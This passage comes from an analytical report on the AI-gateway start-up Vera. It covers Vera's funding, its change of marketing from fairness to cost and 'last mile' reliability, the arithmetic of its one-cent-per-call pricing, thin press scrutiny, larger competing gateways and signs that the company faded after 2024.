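Vera also stood to gain from regulation, since new rules give companies a reason to buy software that helps them comply. Hartley's notes mention preparing for future requirements, and O'Sullivan wrote "We were there" about the signing of President Biden's executive order in her blog summary of it. That reason to buy has since weakened somewhat in the United States. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. The center thinks the same section still builds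 "scaffolding" that a mandatory scheme could use. Licensing would mainly have affected developers, however, and a hotel or bank that uses their models still has to obey existing privacy and discrimination laws.

Her remark that it is too easy to criticise AI "from afar" is a noticeable change from Vera's early blog, where she called on senators to write to Microsoft's chief executive and on regulators to investigate abuses. At Clarifai she had asked for a public pledge never to contribute to autonomous weapons. The later letter contains no such demands and describes a vision of "optimism, pragmatism, and hope". But she signed the April 2023 statement and co-chaired the September working group while running Vera, so she was both criticising and building for at least part of the period.

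She is probably right that building is harder than criticizing. A critic can ask a company to stop leaking private data, but the person who sets the filter has to decide how many good requests to block to prevent those leaks. That doesn't make criticism easy or unnecessary. In their essay on ChatGPT, Cambo and O'Sullivan credited researchers outside OpenAI who tested the model after its public release with bringing "much-needed attention" to its risks.

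## How was Vera received, and what became of it?

In October 2023, Vera announced a $2.7 million pre-seed round led by Differential Venture Partners. Betaworks, Everywhere VC, Essence VC, SaaS Ventures, Greycroft and ATP Ventures also invested. O'Sullivan told AlleyWatch that investors had offered more money than the company set out to raise.

O'Sullivan said that Differential, Vera's lead investor, liked that Vera worked with any model on any cloud and could handle images and code as well as text. She said it also thought the founders' experience suited them to the market. Her account doesn't include any doubts Differential may have had.

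O'Sullivan placed Vera in an "AI risk market" worth an estimated $1.7 billion in 2022 and projected to reach $7.4 billion by 2032. Growth of about 16% a year is healthy but not spectacular for a young software market. She didn't say who made the estimate or what it covered. If it included audits, monitoring and insurance, a bank could spend heavily on AI risk without buying a chat filter.

Some of the $2.7 million may have come through an accelerator, a short programme that invests in and coaches young companies. *Apply to Betaworks' Summer '23 AI Camp* (Borthwick, 2023) offered each chosen company $500,000 and three months of mentoring in New York. Betaworks' *AI Camp* lists Vera as one of twelve companies. If Vera's round included the camp's $500,000, that money made up nearly a fifth of the total.

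Vera is one of the companies in Mozilla's investment fund, Mozilla Ventures, according to Nanabhay's *Backing bold ideas*, but Vera's announcement did not name the fund as an investor. Mozilla Ventures had partnered with Betaworks on its accelerators, so it may have invested in Vera through the camp.

O'Sullivan planned to spend the money on hiring and serving what Vera called "a growing waitlist of customers". She told AlleyWatch that she wanted to harden the platform and start deploying it to those customers within six months. The general release came about a year after the funding announcement, although some customers were already paying before it.

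### From fairness to the "last mile"

In 2023 Vera marketed its product mostly as protection against the risks of AI. FinSMEs described the company as enforcing "privacy, security, and fairness policies", and O'Sullivan told AlleyWatch that the platform reduced the risk of biased models and criminal behaviour.

In her 2024 letter, O'Sullivan also promised lower costs and shorter delays, which she called features "that companies actually want to buy". She still mentioned privacy and security, but not fairness or bias, which neither founder mentions in VentureBeat's report on the October 2024 launch either. The omission is striking because O'Sullivan had spent much of her career on biased labels and discriminatory hiring tools. Vera may well have kept its filters for biased answers, but it no longer presented them as a main reason to buy.

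At the launch she said Vera had focused on "last mile problems", the work between having a promising AI system and safely putting it into use. She told VentureBeat that people expect this work to be quick and treat cutting costs or blocking disinformation as an afterthought, but that it is "actually quite hard". She had described a similar "brick wall" at Parity, which had tried to get model builders and risk managers talking. Vera now sold software by the call, with the appeal that a developer could connect to it in an afternoon.

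The change was partly one of emphasis. In 2023, Betaworks already opened its description of Vera by saying that it "accelerates the adoption of AI in the workplace", and mentioned privacy, security and bias only later. Betaworks also said the platform supported more than 1,400 commercially available models, so a wide choice of models was a selling point before Vera advertised automatic routing. Vera had described itself as a governance platform in its earliest blog post, but at least one of its investors had come to see it differently. Nanabhay lists Vera with companies that build technical infrastructure for AI, separately from "AI governance leaders" such as Credo AI.

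The new pitch probably made Vera easier to sell, since a company can see a lower bill but not a prevented leak. It also put Vera in competition with every company that could route requests cheaply, including some thousands of times its size.

### One cent a call

Vera released its AI Gateway to the public in early October 2024, at one cent per call with a 30-day free trial. O'Sullivan told VentureBeat that the company was already handling "tens of thousands of model requests per month" for a handful of paying customers.

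If every request was billed as one call, 10,000 requests a month would bring in $100, and 90,000 would bring in $900, or $10,800 a year.

Vera's actual revenue may have been higher. Its managed chat window may have had a different price, and O'Sullivan had told AlleyWatch a year earlier that Vera's business model was software as a service, which usually means a subscription. Customers who signed up before the launch could have been paying a fixed monthly fee. Vera might also have counted scanning a question and scanning its answer as two calls, which would double the total. But if the one cent also had to cover the charges for using the model, Vera would have kept less than a cent from each request.

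At that price, even a small company would need a great deal of traffic to support itself. Vera's *About Us* page listed six staff, including the founders, and two advisors in September 2024. If each of the six cost $150,000 a year, a modest guess for engineers in New York and San Francisco, their pay would come to $900,000 a year. Vera would need 7.5 million calls a month to bring in that much, more than 80 times the top of the range O'Sullivan gave.

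A start-up can reasonably launch with figures like these, because investors' money is meant to cover the gap while sales grow. But Vera was still at an early stage. Its handful of customers sent 90,000 requests a month between them, which could come from a few pilot projects or from a few small firms whose staff each asked a couple of questions a day.

### Who judged the product?

Hardly anyone outside Vera publicly assessed its software. AlleyWatch published a friendly Q&A with O'Sullivan. FinSMEs' short notice closely follows the company's description of the product, and oddly calls the product "a conversational assistant". Betaworks, Mozilla Ventures and the firm behind Hartley's podcast had all invested in Vera.

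VentureBeat came closest to an independent judgement of Vera. It reported that Vera's approach "appears to be gaining traction", but the only evidence it gave was O'Sullivan's figure for monthly requests, and it quoted no customers. It also warned that Vera faced competition and would have to show customers clear value, but it didn't name a competitor or compare Vera's filters with others.

A reporter could fairly easily have tested the software by using the free trial to send it a few hundred ordinary office requests, mixed with some card numbers and attempted attacks, and counting the mistakes. Even a short interview with one customer might have revealed whether employees liked the chat window or bypassed it. The coverage included nothing like this, so it is decent evidence that investors and journalists found the founders credible, but almost no evidence about whether the product worked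 well.

### The larger gateways

A much larger company entered the market before Vera did. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, launched a test version of its AI gateway in September 2023. By the general release in May 2024, the gateway had handled more than 500 million requests, according to Cloudflare's *AI Gateway is generally available* (2024). That averages roughly 60 million a month, or nearly 700 times the highest number Vera could have meant by "tens of thousands".

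The comparison is a little unfair, since Cloudflare was counting requests it passed along and managed, which is simpler than checking each one against a customer's policy. But Cloudflare was a cheaper option for a customer who mainly wanted one place to control many models. Its *Pricing* page, updated in August 2026, lists the gateway's core features as free, with charges for premium extras.

Other large companies followed. Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the security company's gateway processed more than 68 trillion tokens in a month. If Vera's 90,000 monthly requests in 2024 had averaged 1,000 tokens each, the gateway's volume would be about 750,000 times Vera's. AI agents account for some of the difference, because they can use far more tokens than a person typing questions. Palo Alto Networks also claims that small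 products which "filter text strings or route a single API call" can't handle the volume of a large business. The company has an interest in saying so, but a bank's security department might easily believe it, especially if the bank already buys its firewalls from Palo Alto Networks.

Google joined in August 2026. Ahmad and Pujare (2026), in *Model routing with Google Cloud API Gateway*, introduced a preview of a service that sends requests to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or an open model from OpenAI. O'Sullivan had promoted Vera as a way to avoid depending on one vendor. Now one of the biggest vendors was offering its competitors' models through its own gateway, which removes part of that reason to buy from a neutral start-up. (A customer would still depend on Google for the gateway itself.)

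Small companies could still raise money in this market. Concentrate AI had recently raised more than $5 million in pre-seed funding, nearly twice Vera's round, when Fortune (2026) carried its press release that June. Its basic gateway is free and passes on the models' charges without a markup. Customers pay for extras such as dedicated support and longer logs, a kind of record-keeping that Vera never seems to have advertised.

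TrustedRouter raised $1.25 million that August. It offers to route requests without being able to read them, using confidential computing, which shields data even from the operator of the machine processing it. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) describes this as a way for businesses to choose among models without giving up privacy. Vera's software had to inspect each prompt, so a hotel worried about sending guests' card numbers to OpenAI also had to decide whether to trust Vera's software with them.

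Protection alone could also attract investors. In November 2026, Vero Security, a similarly named but unrelated company, raised an $11 million seed round to police the AI tools and agents that employees use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*, reports that most big firms still add AI security to somebody's existing job. This supports O'Sullivan's view that checks need to be quick and automatic, since the person responsible for them often has other work.

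The largest success was in routing. Axios reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, for more than $8 billion. So O'Sullivan was right to think that businesses would pay for help choosing between models. Vera had been selling a router for well over a year by the time public information about the company stopped appearing.

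Price may have been one reason Vera didn't benefit more. Augusto Marietti, the chief executive of the gateway company Kong, argues in Sacra's *Augusto Marietti, CEO of Kong, on the end of tokenmaxxing* that people use "AI gateway" for several different markets. He distinguishes brokers like OpenRouter from public gateways like Cloudflare's and from gateways that large companies run behind their own firewalls. According to the interview, a broker charges about 5% of what the customer spends. At 5%, Vera's one-cent fee was higher than a broker's on any request that cost less than 20 cents. The hotel's complaint cost a tenth of a cent to summarise, so Vera's fee for it was 200 times a broker's.

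Vera's price also covered its filters, so a customer who needed them might have found it reasonable. But these customers were often large companies with sensitive data, which in Marietti's scheme tend to want a gateway inside their own network. Vera charged per call, like a service for developers, while promising the kind of control that security departments buy. It might have done better by choosing one of these two markets. Marietti himself sells to security departments, so his categories probably favor Kong a little, but the difference he describes seems real.

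### After the launch

Vera left few public traces after October 2024. In September 2024, the newest post on its blog was *Goodbye, OpenAI*, and it was still the newest in November 2025. The company therefore published no new blog posts in the following year, not even about the general release of its main product.

Norman appears to have left Vera. He was still chief technology officer at the launch, but The Org's *Justin N*, an undated profile, lists that job and another as Vera's head of AI as past positions, and his current job as a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Norman (2025) also describes himself as a Berkeley researcher on the social network Bluesky, where his posts run to November 2025. The Bluesky description alone would be weak evidence, since he had studied at Berkeley while working at Vera, but the two profiles together make his departure likely. Neither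 gives a date or reason for it.

O'Sullivan still called herself chief executive in late 2025. NKU (2025), the page for a cybersecurity symposium at Northern Kentucky University, bills her as "CEO of Vera" for the keynote on 17 October. AAE Speakers' *Liz O’Sullivan*, a booking agency profile last updated on 29 October, gives her the same title. Its biography is almost identical to NKU's, so the two probably share a source and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Both call Vera "the AI reliability platform", which continues the move away from the language of fairness and governance.

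Those are the last dated signs that O'Sullivan was running Vera. There seems to have been no public announcement of a sale, closure or further funding. At the salaries assumed above, $2.7 million would have paid six people for three years, until about October 2026, with nothing left for computing or rent. Unless sales grew substantially, Vera would have needed more money or fewer staff well before then. It may have carried on with a few customers, as small software companies often do, but its inactive blog and a co-founder's apparent departure make it more likely that the business had shrunk or stopped.

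Information about O'Sullivan's company is harder to find because another company has the same name. The other Vera launched in April 2026 to help businesses introduce AI, according to TechIntelPro's *Vera Launches Human-Led AI Integration for Enterprise Performance* (2026). Its founders are Ghazaleh Samandari, a behavioural scientist, and Julie Cropp Gareleck, a strategist, and it has no apparent connection to O'Sullivan's company.
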